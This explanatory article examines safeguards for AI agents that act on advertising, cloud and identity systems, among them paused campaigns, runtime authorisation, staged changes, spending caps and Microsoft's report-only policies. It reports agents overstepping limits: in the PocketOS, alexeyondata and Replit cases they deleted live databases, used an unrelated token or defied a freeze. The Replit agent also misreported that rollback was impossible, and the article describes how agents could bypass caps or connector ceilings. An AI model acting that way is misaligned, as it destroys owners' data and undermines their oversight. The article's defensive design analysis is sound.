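Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, published a design in October 2026 that turns permission into a reservation. If an advertising platform used it, launching the shop's campaign would work like this:

1. The agent asks to activate a particular campaign.
2. A separate checker confirms that this fits the task the owner approved and that its information is current. It then issues a reservation that covers only that activation and works once.
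3. If the rules or any relevant facts change, the system voids the reservation and suspends the task until the checker authorises it again.
4. If nothing relevant changes, the system activates the campaign and uses up the reservation.

An agent that repeats the same request gets the original receipt back. This could prevent the duplicate campaigns that Base44 warns can follow a timeout.

Zhu and Wang tested 48 pairs of cases, each with one agent that stayed within its approved task and one that drifted outside it. The system let all 48 legitimate tasks finish and stopped all 48 that drifted. A simple list of permitted actions let 33 of the drifting tasks reach a forbidden state. Only five cases involved permission that had gone out of date, and the system required new authorisation in all five. Most of the cases tested other faults, such as an agent giving itself a broader goal.

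Somebody still has to declare which facts are relevant. If the shop's declaration covers the campaign but not who is in its audiences, the 9,000 new subscribers do not void the reservation. If it covers too much, harmless changes keep suspending the launch. The system also blocks an action when it lacks the information to decide, which is safe for advertising but can stop useful work.

### Holding back a whole task

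Some errors become visible only when several actions are considered together. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that investigates a service failure. It reads logs that happen to contain a secret key, summarises them, and prepares a message for on-call staff. Each step is reasonable, but the message could reveal the key.

Cordon, a research system from June 2026, delays all of a task's effects until a single decision. It applies the agent's file edits to a shadow copy, which the agent can read, and leaves the real files unchanged. It holds messages and other outward actions in an outbox. Cordon also records which results the agent used to produce later ones, so it can trace a message back to the logs the agent used. At the end, it checks the edits, messages and permissions together, then either releases the approved effects or discards the edits and cancels the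 messages.

Chen and colleagues tested 45 risky tasks, including leaking secrets, changing sensitive files and deleting many files. Without protection, the agent caused the harmful effect in all 45. Versions of existing defences stopped 14 in time, detected five too late and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers built the tasks around the kinds of risk Cordon was designed to handle, so its perfect score is less impressive than it would be on tasks written by someone else.

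In a test that approved every request, Cordon moderately increased the average task time, from 25.6 seconds to 31.4, including the wait for approval. On samples from two standard sets of harmless tasks, the agent did about as well with Cordon as without it. In all 15 trials of discarding failed work, Cordon restored the files and let the task continue. The best of three methods using Git, a common tool for tracking changes to files, succeeded in 12.

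Cordon can hold back only actions that pass through it and whose effects it can observe. An unsupported plug-in could bypass Cordon and send a message, and an outside service could do something Cordon doesn't detect. Once a message has left the outbox, Cordon can record that it was sent and help people deal with the consequences, but it can't recall the message. Cordon would also need a suitable rule to catch the shop's original mistake, since setting a 5,000-dollar budget doesn't reveal a secret or delete files.

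Holding back every request to Meta would be awkward because the agent has to build the campaign from the top down. Cordon would fit the shop better if it let the agent create the 17 paused objects and held back only the 17 activations. The owner could then approve all the activations in one decision, though Meta would still receive them as separate changes.

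## Harm that needs no activation

Even if an agent can't activate anything, it can change a campaign that is already running or delete a database. It can also pass on customers' data while building a paused campaign. Some of its tools, such as one that sends email, have no paused state.

### Edits to running campaigns

Suppose the shop's campaign has run properly for a month at $50 a day. At 5 p.m. on a Friday, the owner asks the agent to raise the daily budget to $60 for the weekend. The agent repeats its earlier conversion error and sets the budget to $6,000. Because the campaign is already running, the change takes effect without anyone activating it. If spending is even, the campaign has spent about $16,000 by 9 a.m. on Monday instead of $160.

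Meta's tool list doesn't show which fields the connector's update tool can change, but Birch's guide suggests what some of them are. Birch's assistant, which works through the connector, can change budgets, schedules, bids and audiences, and swap the creative in an ad.

Swapping the creative triggers a new review, but according to Meta, an ad that wasn't paused when it entered review is ready to run when the review ends. If the agent swapped in a picture with last year's prices, customers could see it as soon as Meta approved it.

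Requests that cover many campaigns at once are riskier. One of Birch's sample prompts sets a $50 budget for campaigns with "testing" in their names and active campaigns with "bot" in theirs. Read literally, this prompt would also change the budget of an active campaign called "Bottle-green coats". Birch's users can schedule budget changes and approve them in advance, so a mistake like this could recur every week without anyone checking it.

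An edit that switches something off can also do harm. If an agent misreads a request and pauses a shop's holiday campaign, it spends no money, but the shop loses sales until somebody notices.

With some connectors, most of what an agent can do is edit existing objects. *Windsor.ai write actions* lists the tools that Windsor.ai's connector provides for each of five advertising platforms. An agent can set campaign budgets on all five but create campaigns only on Google and Meta. A rule that new campaigns start paused would have nothing to apply to on Microsoft, LinkedIn and TikTok.

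The nearest equivalent to a paused start is a proposed edit, which the system stores as a draft while the live object stays unchanged. Microsoft's policy-writing agent works this way, changing an existing policy only after an administrator approves. Railway, which hosts other companies' programs and databases, has a similar feature called staged changes. Railway's Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that a customer can add a service, change a setting and remove a database, then read all the changes together and discard any of them before the rest take effect.

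Meta's tool list has no tool for drafting an edit. The account rules that Levitan and Patel describe can stop an agent from changing budgets, but they also block changes the owner wants. The agent could instead create a paused copy of the campaign with the new budget, and the owner could then pause the original and enable the copy. Default-off design would cover this change because the copy is a new object. However, the copy may have to restart Meta's learning phase, and both campaigns will spend money if the owner forgets to pause the original.

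### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software helps car rental businesses manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The company's founder, Crane, described the deletion the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

PocketOS was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing routine work in the staging environment, a separate version of the system for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume on Railway's servers.

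The agent needed an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses, and Crane says nobody there knew it could also delete storage. The agent sent one request to Railway's API, which didn't require confirmation. Nine seconds later, the live database and the backups that PocketOS could see were gone.

The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental businesses had no record of the customers who arrived to collect their cars. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data.

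Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disasters, and Abdelwahab reports that PocketOS got all its data back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* also reported the recovery.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether customers could limit a token's powers. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers. According to Abdelwahab, customers could already limit a token to one project and one environment, but the page for creating tokens didn't make this option obvious. In both accounts, an agent doing test work was able to use a credential for live data. Meta's guide to its connectors advises developers to avoid this by using separate apps for development and production.

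When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and listed the rules it had broken. This "confession", as Crane calls it, is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model's explanation of its actions can be plausible but wrong. Still, the rule the agent quoted against destructive actions referred to Git commands, and the agent had deleted the volume with a web request. A rule that lists forbidden commands can miss a different command that does more damage.

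Creating objects in a paused state could not have helped, because the agent created nothing. Staged changes might have helped, but the agent bypassed them by calling the API directly. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's own connector, which gives agents a fixed set of tools and leaves no tokens on the user's machine. Abdelwahab's claim that this makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong, because an agent with the safer connector could still find an old token in a forgotten file, as this one did.

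### Recovery periods and deletion protection

Before the incident, Railway kept volumes deleted through its website, the route people usually took, for 48 hours in case customers wanted them back. It immediately erased volumes deleted through its API, which the agent used. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated May 1, announced that API deletions would now have the same 48-hour delay. This delay would probably have prevented most of the damage to PocketOS, since Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes.

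A recovery period works only if somebody notices the deletion in time. A paused campaign stays off however long the owner ignores it, but a deleted volume is permanently lost when its 48-hour recovery period ends. The shop's weekend lasts 64 hours, so if an agent deleted the order database just as the owner left for the weekend, the last chance to recover it would pass on Sunday afternoon. The recovery period should be longer than the longest time the system goes unchecked, and the agent shouldn't be able to shorten it.

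Deletion protection is closer to default-off design. The system rejects deletions until somebody switches the protection off, so the data stays if nobody acts. alexeyondata's *How I Dropped Our Production Database* describes adding it after a February 2026 accident that began with an attempt to clean up.

The accident involved Claude Code and Terraform, a tool that builds and removes servers, databases and networks according to written instructions. Terraform records what it has built in a state file. alexeyondata had changed computers and left this file behind, so Terraform had no record of the existing system and began building a second one. alexeyondata cancelled the job and told Claude Code to delete only the duplicates, then gave it an archive containing the old state file for comparison.

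The agent replaced the current state file with the old one and ran Terraform's destroy command, which removes everything the state file lists. That list now included a live course platform with two and a half years of students' work. The automatic backups were deleted too. Amazon, which hosted the platform, found a copy that alexeyondata couldn't see and restored it 24 hours later.

With deletion protection on, the destroy command should have failed when it reached the database. But alexeyondata points out that a typed command can still turn the protection off. An agent with permission to run that command could remove the protection and then delete the database, just as an agent with permission to activate campaigns can create a paused one and then start it. alexeyondata now runs every destructive command by hand.

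Recovery is also worth testing in advance, because the agent may be wrong about whether it will work. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, despite a freeze on changes. Vanlightly writes that the agent told the user, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and got the data back.

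Levitan and Patel write that an agent can delete campaigns and custom audiences through Meta's connector. Nobody can restore a deleted campaign, so the owner can let the agent pause campaigns but reserve deletion for a person. Meta lists no tool for pausing a custom audience, so the shop should keep its own copy of any customer list it has uploaded.

### Side effects of creating something

Creating an inactive object can have effects of its own, before anyone has had a chance to review it.

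The most serious harm may be the disclosure of personal data. To aim ads at past customers, or to exclude them, the shop gives Meta a list of them. Meta's connector has a tool that uploads this list in scrambled form, but Meta can still match the entries against its own users. Even if the campaign that needs the list is never enabled, the shop has already shared the information. If some customers had asked the shop not to share their details, removing them from the audience later would not undo the disclosure.

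Birch's assistant can set up an audience based on a customer list, but the user uploads the list on Meta's website. This gives the owner a chance to check the file before it leaves the shop.

Creating an inactive object can also send notifications. If an agent creates a calendar appointment and marks it "tentative", the calendar may still send every guest an invitation. Some systems let a program create a record without notifying anyone, and a connector could always use that option.

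An inactive object may also cost money. alexeyondata's system now runs a nightly test that builds a database from the latest backup, checks that it works and then stops it. The stopped database uses no computing time, but alexeyondata still pays for its storage. Microsoft's policy-writing agent uses no billable computing units for its initial scan, but it does use them to create a report-only policy. The amount is small, averaging less than one unit per run.

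Some limits count inactive objects. Meta limits the number of ads for each Facebook Page and counts ads in review as well as running ads. Because a paused ad can enter review, an agent that created hundreds of them might temporarily use up capacity the business needed for other ads. Inactive objects can also block new ones by holding their names. A suspended Kubernetes job keeps its name, so creating another job with that name in the same namespace will fail.

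Platforms may also limit how often a program makes changes. Porter Metrics' *Meta Ads MCP ban* reports that in May 2026 Meta set a limit of four ad-set budget changes an hour. If an agent tried four budgets on one ad set and left the wrong one in place, the owner might have to wait to correct it, though pausing the ad set would still stop the spending. Porter Metrics also warns that Meta treats bursts of automated requests, such as a hundred campaigns launched in two minutes, as abnormal. If Meta reacts to the number of requests, creating the campaigns paused would not help.

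An agent can avoid most of these effects by keeping its plan outside the platform until someone approves it, as with AdKit's drafts and Base44's briefs. However, the platform can't check the plan in the meantime.

### Actions with no inactive form

An email can wait as a draft, but once the agent calls a tool that sends it, it can't be paused and the recipient can read it. A bank transfer is similar unless the bank holds it for a second person to authorise. The best protection is a connector that lets the agent prepare the message or payment but has no tool for sending it.

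If the agent has to send messages itself, the software can delay them. For example, it might hold each email for an hour and let anyone in the office cancel it, since the owner may remember that the price in it was wrong. As with a recovery period, the action goes ahead if nobody responds. It would be better to count the delay in working hours, because nobody is likely to be there to cancel an email at 3 a.m. An email written on Friday night would then be held until Monday.

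Boosting, which means paying to show an existing social media post to more people, is harder to classify. Meta's connector can boost Instagram posts, but Meta's documentation doesn't make clear whether a boost starts paused. According to the introduction to the tool list, tools that make changes "create entities in a paused state". The descriptions of the three tools for creating campaigns, ad sets and ads repeat this, but the boost tool's description does not. Birch is similarly unclear. It promises that everything its assistant creates starts paused, but its instructions for boosts mention only a plan that the user confirms first. If the user leaves out the budget or duration, Meta's defaults apply.

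An owner should assume that a boost starts spending immediately until a test shows otherwise. The owner could test this by running a boost for a single day on the smallest budget Meta accepts, while ready to check its status and stop it. If the boost starts live, the owner can block the tool. Birch's assistant can also make an ordinary ad from an existing post on the business's Page, and that ad would start paused.

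The documentation for Synup's boost tool, *create_post_boost*, describes a setting that delays spending for a chosen number of hours after the post goes live. The default is normally zero, so an agent that leaves the setting out gets no delay. The tool rejects daily budgets above 500,000 cents (5,000 dollars), so the shop's original mistake would fall just within the limit, and a boost can run for up to 90 days.

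While a boost is still waiting for its post to appear, the agent can cancel it before it spends any money. After that, the agent needs Synup's *stop_post_boost* tool, which ends a live boost permanently. The tool requires an ID number that appears only in the response to the original request, and no other tool can look it up. If a timeout kept the agent from receiving that response, the agent could not stop the spending through the connector.

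### A test for coverage

Before giving an agent a new tool, the person responsible can ask four questions:

1. **Does the tool only create new objects?** If it can also change or delete live ones, a paused start covers only part of what it does.
2. **Does creating the object affect anything else?** It helps to create one with made-up data, then look for emails, uploads, charges and used-up limits.
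3. **Does the main effect need a separate request that the agent can't make?** If the agent can make that request too, a person doesn't control the start.
4. **Would the object stay off if nobody looked at it for a month?** If not, the tool offers a delay, and somebody has to watch the clock.

Default-off design fully covers the tool only if the answers are yes, no, yes and yes.

Suppose the shop's owner wants the agent to create discount codes. A tool that can only add disabled codes passes if adding a code notifies nobody and only the owner can enable it. The tool fails the fourth question if the agent can set a start date on which the shop's software enables the code. A tool that issues refunds fails the third question if a single request sends the money. The owner could instead let the agent fill in a refund request, which a staff member would check and pay.

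## Objects left switched off

A campaign is safe when left off, but a security rule gives no protection until someone enables it. Suppose an agent creates a policy requiring a code from a phone at every sign-in, but leaves it in report-only mode, and nobody turns it on. Six months later, someone signs in with a stolen password. Entra allows the sign-in and logs that the policy would have required a code, which helps only with a later investigation.

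CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, recommends starting policies in report-only mode and testing them thoroughly, but it notes that Microsoft Entra enforces a policy only when it is set to On. *Risky Users Without Enforcement*, a check by the security company Tenable for policies on compromised accounts, also accepts only policies that are set to On.

Attic Security's software adds Conditional Access rules to customers' systems in report-only mode. The company also built a check that reminds administrators to review which users each rule would affect, make any exceptions and enable the rule. If an administrator ignores the reminder, the system remains as exposed as before.

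### Rules that never leave testing

Website owners often leave protective rules at the testing stage. A Content Security Policy lists the scripts and other content that a browser may load on a web page, which can stop code that an attacker has inserted. It too has a report-only mode. *Complex Security Policy?*, by Roth, Barron and colleagues, examined archived copies of 10,000 highly ranked websites. Of the 449 sites that tested content restrictions in report-only mode, 251 (56 percent) never enforced any, according to extracts in *Deployed CSP Analysis*. The copies dated from 2012 to 2018, as *Fetch Me If You Can* (2026) notes, so some sites may have enforced a policy later.

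Email protections are also often left switched off. The owner of an internet domain can publish a DMARC record, which sets out how other mail systems should handle messages that falsely claim to come from that domain. *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) found that about half of the domains with such a record had set it to "none", which requests no action. One participant interviewed for *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols* (2017) suggested that owners fear they have forgotten something and that their own email will bounce. An administrator has more reason to worry about switching the rule on than about leaving it off, because people soon complain about a blocked invoice but may not report a forged email.

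### Policies that switch themselves on

Since late 2023, Microsoft has created Conditional Access policies in its customers' systems in report-only mode, and it turns them on later if the customer does nothing. Microsoft creates these "Microsoft-managed policies" itself rather than through an AI agent. When its policy-writing agent creates a policy, an administrator has to turn it on.

Microsoft says administrators can turn a managed policy on early, set it to Off, or exclude accounts such as those kept for emergencies. They can't rename or delete the policy, but they can duplicate it and edit the copy to make larger changes.

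In its November 2023 announcement, Microsoft defended the timer with figures from its own business customers. In 2017, only 0.7 percent of monthly active users used multifactor authentication. Microsoft made it free in 2018, and the figure rose to 1.8 percent over the next year. In 2019 Microsoft began turning it on by default for new customers, and more than 80 percent left it on. When Microsoft extended the default to existing customers, more than 94 percent kept it. Customers with these defaults had 80 percent fewer compromises than customers without them. The two groups may have differed in other ways, however, because the existing customers were often small and had never changed their security settings.

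Microsoft compared the policies to seat belts, which almost nobody fitted until manufacturers had to install them. Unlike a seat belt, however, a mistaken policy can lock employees out of their accounts.

Microsoft has since cut the minimum wait by two thirds:

| Date | Minimum time in report-only mode | Notice before activation |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 90 days | Promised, but no period given |
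| March 2024 | More than 90 days for the first three policies | 28 days |
| February 2025 | 45 days for two new policies | 28 days |
| August 2026 | 30 days | 2 weeks |

*Act now* (Gupta, 2024) announced the extension after customers asked for more time to prepare. *New Microsoft-managed policies to raise your identity security posture* (Gupta, 2025) gave the wait as 45 days. Entra Diff's *Managed Policies*, which compares versions of Microsoft's documentation, shows that the wait was cut to 30 days. Microsoft may shorten it further if it says so in its notices.

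A policy introduced in autumn 2026 followed the 30-day schedule. It applies when Microsoft thinks an account is very likely compromised, for example because its password has leaked. The user must then give a second proof of identity and change the password, though a user who signs in without a password may only have to sign in again. Microsoft sent a reminder on October 14 and planned to switch the policy on in the week of October 28 unless the administrator had already chosen On or Off (Marcussen, 2026, *MC1507808*).

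An administrator who left for three weeks on October 10 could have missed both the reminder and the activation. But waiting was also risky, because Microsoft had retired an older kind of risk policy on October 1, and Marcussen warned that many organisations now had no such protection and hadn't noticed.

### What administrators objected to

*Auto rollout of Conditional Access policies in Microsoft Entra ID* (Gupta, February 2024) reported that Microsoft had put the policies into more than 500,000 tenants (customers' separate systems). The post called the policies suggestions and didn't mention the 90-day deadline. One reader asked whether the policies would ever turn on automatically, and another explained that they would.

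JoeGhaly, a commenter from a company that advises Microsoft customers, supported creating the policies automatically but not enabling them. Large organisations plan changes on their own schedules, and a customer might not notice the policy for 90 days. JoeGhaly had encouraged clients to enable it but told those not yet planning to do so to turn it off. Microsoft replied that customers who needed more time could turn it off.

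The deadline can therefore lead a cautious administrator to turn off a protective policy, which may then stay off. Turning it off should also end the report-only results that the administrator needs to prepare. A better way to gain time is to duplicate the policy, leave the copy in report-only mode and turn off the original, since the copy works like any ordinary policy.

Another commenter, MikeCrowley, found it intrusive that the policies would turn on even where a customer already had equivalent ones. Microsoft conceded this in March, saying it would not enforce a managed policy if the customer had an equal or stricter one switched on. A reader of that announcement reported being unable to edit or turn off one managed policy for partners and vendors. If that was more than a temporary fault, Microsoft could not tell from such customers' silence whether they agreed.

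Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft-Managed Conditional Access Policies Coming to Eligible Tenants* (2023) objected to the cost. One of the first three policies moves customers from an older form of multifactor authentication, included in cheaper plans, to one that needs a premium licence.

One of the 2025 policies blocks device code flow, which lets somebody sign in on a device such as a printer by completing the process on a second device. Attackers can start such a sign-in and trick someone else into completing it. To limit disruption, Microsoft chose customers that had not used device code flow in the previous 25 days, but that criterion can't identify customers that are about to need it. The commenter DevLunsford expected trouble because their office's printers sent email by a method that Microsoft was about to end, and the replacement depended on device code flow. DevLunsford also said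 that the policy ignored the exclusions they had added.

### When silence can count as consent

If a timer enables a paused object unless an administrator objects, silence counts as agreement. But the administrator may be silent because they are on holiday or because the notice went to a mailbox that nobody reads. Timed activation is defensible if enabling the object would be better than leaving it off even when nobody has read the notice.

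How long an AI-created object should stay off while awaiting review depends on the costs of leaving a useful object off and of enabling a faulty one. Suppose a security policy would stop some attacks that use stolen passwords. If such an attack would cost a business $20,000 and has a 1 percent chance of happening in any month, leaving the policy off costs $200 a month on average. If enabling it without review has a 5 percent chance of locking staff out for a day, at a cost of $1,000, the expected cost is $50. After about a week, further delay costs more than the lockout risk, unless the extra time makes a review much more likely.

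The autumn 2026 policy fits this reasoning fairly well. Most people it wrongly interrupts would lose a few minutes, though anyone who has not set up a second proof of identity could be stuck. The case for automatically blocking device code flow is weaker, because the block could stop a meeting-room device from working altogether. In April 2025, *Policy changes for Microsoft Teams devices using device code flow authentication* (dimehta, 2025) urged customers with such devices to prepare exclusion lists as soon as possible.

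A timer on the shop's campaign would be indefensible. It would start spending $5,000 a day precisely because nobody had looked at the budget.

Security rules written by an AI agent are a harder case than Microsoft's policies. Microsoft puts much the same policy into many organisations, so someone is likely to notice a fault in one of them, and Microsoft can then delay enforcement in the others. An agent may write a rule for a single organisation, with an error that only its own staff could recognise. If they don't check the rule, a timer would enforce the error. An agent's rule should therefore stay off until a person enables it, unless someone has already approved that kind of rule and the exceptions it must contain.

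### How strongly people stay with a default

Any rule for neglected objects determines what happens when people don't respond, so it matters how often people leave a default unchanged. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. Each set compared people who had to opt in with people who had to opt out.

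Making an option the default increased its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, which is usually considered a medium-sized effect. The estimate was 0.63 after accounting for results that came from the same study or article. For yes-or-no choices, the average difference was about 27 percentage points. With an average effect, if 40 out of 100 people would opt in, about 67 would be enrolled if they had to opt out instead.

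Results varied widely around that average. Of the 58 studies, 46 showed a statistically significant increase, ten showed no significant effect and two showed a decrease. About 98 percent of the variation reflected differences between studies rather than sampling error. Defaults had more influence when people were likely to see them as a recommendation or as the status quo, though this finding relied on two coders' ratings of each study's design.

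In *The Limits of Defaults*, White (2021) used this variation to question claims that default effects are powerful and law-like. Across four experiments, White found that defaults mattered more when people had to decide quickly, and had little or no advantage when decisions took longer. Giving an administrator 30 days to decide about a managed policy does not necessarily weaken the default, because the administrator may spend little of that time thinking about it, or may never open the notice and so make no decision.

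The 27-point average can't predict how many paused campaigns people will forget. The shop's owner asked for the campaign and expects to launch it, whereas an administrator didn't ask for Microsoft's policy. Microsoft's figures are closer to the administrator's situation, but they measure optional use as a share of users and default use as a share of customers, so subtracting one from the other is misleading. Together, the studies and Microsoft's figures give good reason to expect many objects to stay in the state they start in.

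### Stray drafts

Inactive objects can also accumulate without anyone requesting them. Baseline Security Mode, a Microsoft 365 feature, gathers recommended security settings in one place. Microsoft (2026) explained in a March notice that between November 2025 and early February 2026, the feature created two disabled draft policies in some customers' systems after an administrator had opened it. The drafts did not affect security, but they could appear under the name of the administrator who had signed in.

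A colleague could easily have mistaken the stray draft policies for deliberate work. According to Microsoft, administrators create such policies, which can require stronger sign-in for administrators or block older sign-in methods. If one of the drafts blocked older sign-in methods, a colleague who enabled it to finish the job could have stopped the office scanner from sending email.

Microsoft changed the feature to create policies only when an administrator asks for them, and said it would remove the unintended drafts. Removing them requires a way to distinguish them from drafts that somebody wanted. Objects an agent creates likewise need a record of who asked for each one and why. If the shop's agent built one abandoned campaign of 17 objects each week, the account would gain 884 objects in a year. The owner would find it harder to spot the campaign that needed review, and any of the others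 could start by mistake, as Knight Capital's dormant code did.

### Wait, expire or activate

A system can leave a neglected object waiting indefinitely, delete it after a set time, or activate it.

| Rule | A campaign with the wrong budget | A security rule |
|---|---|---|
| Wait indefinitely | Spends nothing, but could start by mistake later | Protects nobody |
| Expire | Disappears; the owner must rebuild it if they still want it | Protects nobody, and the reminder to enable it may disappear too |
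| Activate | Starts spending $5,000 a day | Protects people, but may lock some out |

For campaigns, expiry is usually the best of the three. The shop could have a script delete any campaign that has stayed paused for 60 days, after a warning in the last week. This also removes stale configurations. The owner should be able to extend the deadline, since an agent might build a Christmas campaign in August. Before deleting a campaign, the script must save a copy of its settings and check that it has never run, since the paused label doesn't show this.

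Expiry is a poor choice for security rules, because it removes the rule without fixing the weakness. An organisation could instead keep the rule in report-only mode, remind the administrator, and after two weeks notify a second person as well. The reminders should stop only when somebody enables the rule or records a reason for rejecting it.

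## Limiting the damage after activation

Creating a campaign in a paused state no longer prevents harm once the owner switches it on with the wrong budget. The cost then depends on how fast the campaign spends, how soon somebody notices, and whether a limit stops it first.

### How much an activated mistake can cost

Let *r* be the amount the campaign spends per day, *t* the number of days until somebody notices and pauses it, and *C* the amount still available under a spending cap. The most the shop can lose is:

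exposure = the smaller of *r* × *t* and *C*

At $5,000 a day, a mistake that the owner notices after three days costs up to $15,000. A $500 cap on the account would limit the loss to that amount. The campaign would reach the cap in 2.4 hours, and the bill would then stop growing even if the owner took a month to notice.

A cap also weakens the financial case for reviewing campaigns. Without a cap, a $200 check that catches half of all budget errors is worthwhile if more than about 3 percent of campaigns contain such an error. If a cap limits the loss to $500, the check is worthwhile only if more than 80 percent do. But this applies only to overspending. If an ad mistakenly offers a $200 coat for $20, the shop could lose far more on the orders than it pays Meta for the ad.

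The formula assumes that the campaign spends evenly, stops as soon as somebody notices, and never exceeds the cap. The assumption of even spending is the least realistic. According to *Version 24.0*, Meta's notes for a newer version of its API, Meta may exceed a daily budget by up to 75 percent, rather than the previous 25 percent. Three days at the new limit could therefore cost the shop $26,250 instead of $15,000.

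| Platform | Most it can spend in a day | Limit over a longer period | With a mistaken budget of $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1.75 times the daily budget | 7 times the daily budget, Sunday to Saturday | $8,750 a day, $35,000 a week |
| Google Ads (most campaigns) | 2 times | 30.4 times in a month | $10,000 a day, $152,000 a month |
| ChatGPT ads | 2 times | 7 times in seven days | $10,000 a day, $35,000 a week |

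The Google figures come from Google's *Why daily costs might exceed your average daily budget*, and the ChatGPT figures come from OpenAI's *Daily budgets*. Advertisers can't opt out of Google's variation in daily spending, and campaigns where they pay only for conversions have no daily limit, according to Google's *About overdelivery and your average daily budget*.

The weekly and monthly limits give little protection against a wrong budget because the platform calculates them from that budget. A lifetime budget, which Meta offers as an alternative to a daily one, has the same weakness. If the owner wanted to spend $500 over ten days and the agent made its usual conversion error, multiplying the amount by 100, the campaign could spend $50,000. A cap is more useful if somebody other than the agent sets it.

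### Caps on accounts and campaigns

According to Meta, a new account spending cap counts only what the account spends after the cap is set, and a value of zero means no cap.

Orbee's *About Meta's Ad Account Spending Limit* describes the cap as a lifetime limit, which doesn't renew each month but lasts until the money runs out or somebody changes it. At the correct $50 a day, the shop's campaign would use up $500 in ten days, and then every ad in the account would stop. The owner could avoid this by resetting the count every Monday. A normal week costs about $350, so the cap would rarely interrupt a correct campaign, while a faulty one could spend no more than $500 before the next reset. The owner should reset it by hand after looking at the week's spending, because an automatic reset could let a faulty campaign spend another $500 every week.

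Orbee notes that ads still appear as active after the account reaches the cap, so they can resume immediately. If the owner raises the cap to restart the good ads without first pausing the faulty campaign, that campaign resumes too.

Changing the cap requires admin access, according to LeadEnforce's *Meta ad account spending limits explained*, which warns that a launch can stall if only one person has that access. An agent might still get around the restriction, since a single request to Meta's API can raise or delete the cap, or reset the count. The connector's general update tool covers campaigns, ad sets and ads, not the account itself, but an agent that finds an admin's token could write a script to send the request.

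Another unit error is easy to make because the API returns the cap in cents but takes dollars when a program changes it. A script that read a $500 cap as 50000 and sent the same number back would set a cap of $50,000.

Meta also lets advertisers cap spending on a single campaign, which leaves the shop's other ads running if the faulty one reaches its limit. This cap is easier for an agent to change because it is one of the campaign's own fields, so the owner should test whether the update tool in Meta's connector can edit it. According to Meta's *Ad Campaign Group*, editing the cap or the budget doesn't automatically change the campaign's last-updated time. A program that checks that time for recent edits could therefore miss a new cap.

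A third-party Meta connector listed by Glama lets the agent set the spending cap when it creates a campaign. The cap can catch an error that affects only the budget, but an agent that misunderstands the currency will probably get both the budget and the cap wrong. Snap lists the lifetime cap for Snapchat campaigns as optional, so an agent can leave it out.

Google itself limits daily spending on some accounts. An advertiser who pays by direct debit can request a higher limit through a form, and Google replies within two business days, according to Google's *About direct debit daily spending limits*. An agent could fill in the form, but Google decides whether to grant the request. For other accounts, Google may remove the limit after the advertiser verifies its identity. These limits are unreliable protection for the shop because Google chooses the amount and may remove a direct debit limit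 after about eight weeks if it considers the account safe.

### Ceilings in the connector

A connector can block a large budget before the request reaches the platform. For example, the unofficial connector mcp-microsoft-ads has a default ceiling of 1,000 on daily budgets and rejects bids above 50 per click, according to Glama. The ceilings are in the account's currency, so 1,000 is a few dollars in Japanese yen but more than $3,000 in Kuwaiti dinars.

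These ceilings limit the rate of spending but not the total. A campaign with a budget of 1,000 a day can still spend 3,000 in three days. The connector's documentation describes a check on each amount but no limit on their sum, so an agent could presumably create ten such campaigns and commit the account to 10,000 a day.

These ceilings can't limit the cost of the connector's apply_recommendation tool, which has also had little testing. Microsoft's platform rejected every type of recommendation on the developer's account, so the project has tested the tool only against simulated responses. An owner who wants a predictable limit should leave it switched off.

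A budget ceiling also has to suit the business. The PyPI page for *burnr8*, a connector to Google Ads, includes a sample configuration that caps the daily budget at $10,000. If the shop copied this setting, the mistaken $5,000 would still go through.

Both connectors read their ceilings from environment variables. A coding agent running on the same computer might be able to edit the file that holds these variables, and the new ceiling would apply after a restart. Running the connector on a machine that the agent can't access prevents this.

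| Limit | What it restricts | Who can raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's account cap | Total spending in the account | An admin, or a program with an admin's token |
| Meta's campaign cap | Total spending on one campaign | Anyone who can edit that field, possibly including the agent |
| Google's limit on some accounts | Spending per day | Google |
| Ceilings in mcp-microsoft-ads | Each budget or bid sent through the connector | Anyone who can change the connector's settings |

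The account rules that Levitan and Patel describe restrict who can change a budget on Meta, but not the size of the change. If an approved person types the wrong number, only a cap or a ceiling will limit the cost.

### Noticing sooner

The owner can also reduce the loss by finding the error faster. Meta's trigger-based rules can respond to performance figures as well as to edits. Meta reports that 99 percent of changes in those figures reach the rules within about 7.5 minutes.

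Suppose a rule responds when the campaign spends more than $100 in a day. The correct campaign should never trigger it, because it should spend at most $87.50 ($50 plus 75 percent). The faulty campaign would pass $100 after about 29 minutes. If a program paused the campaign as soon as the rule responded, the loss would be about $126.

If the rule only emails the owner on Friday evening, it may save nothing, just as Knight Capital gained nothing from the 97 emails its staff didn't read. These rules are also available only through the API, so a small shop would probably need a developer to set one up.

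### Switching a policy on in five phases

An administrator can limit how many people a faulty access policy affects by rolling it out in phases. Microsoft's policy-writing agent can plan a phased rollout for any report-only policy that covers all users, including policies the agent didn't write. The plan has five phases, so the organisation needs at least five groups of users that its Conditional Access policies use or have used.

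The agent puts small, low-risk groups first and the groups most likely to have trouble last. According to Microsoft, it considers each group's size, how often its members sign in, how existing policies have affected them, which security controls already work for them, and whether administrators have recently changed policies for the group. The administrator can move groups between phases before accepting the plan, and can still change any phase that hasn't begun.

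The rollout then works like this:

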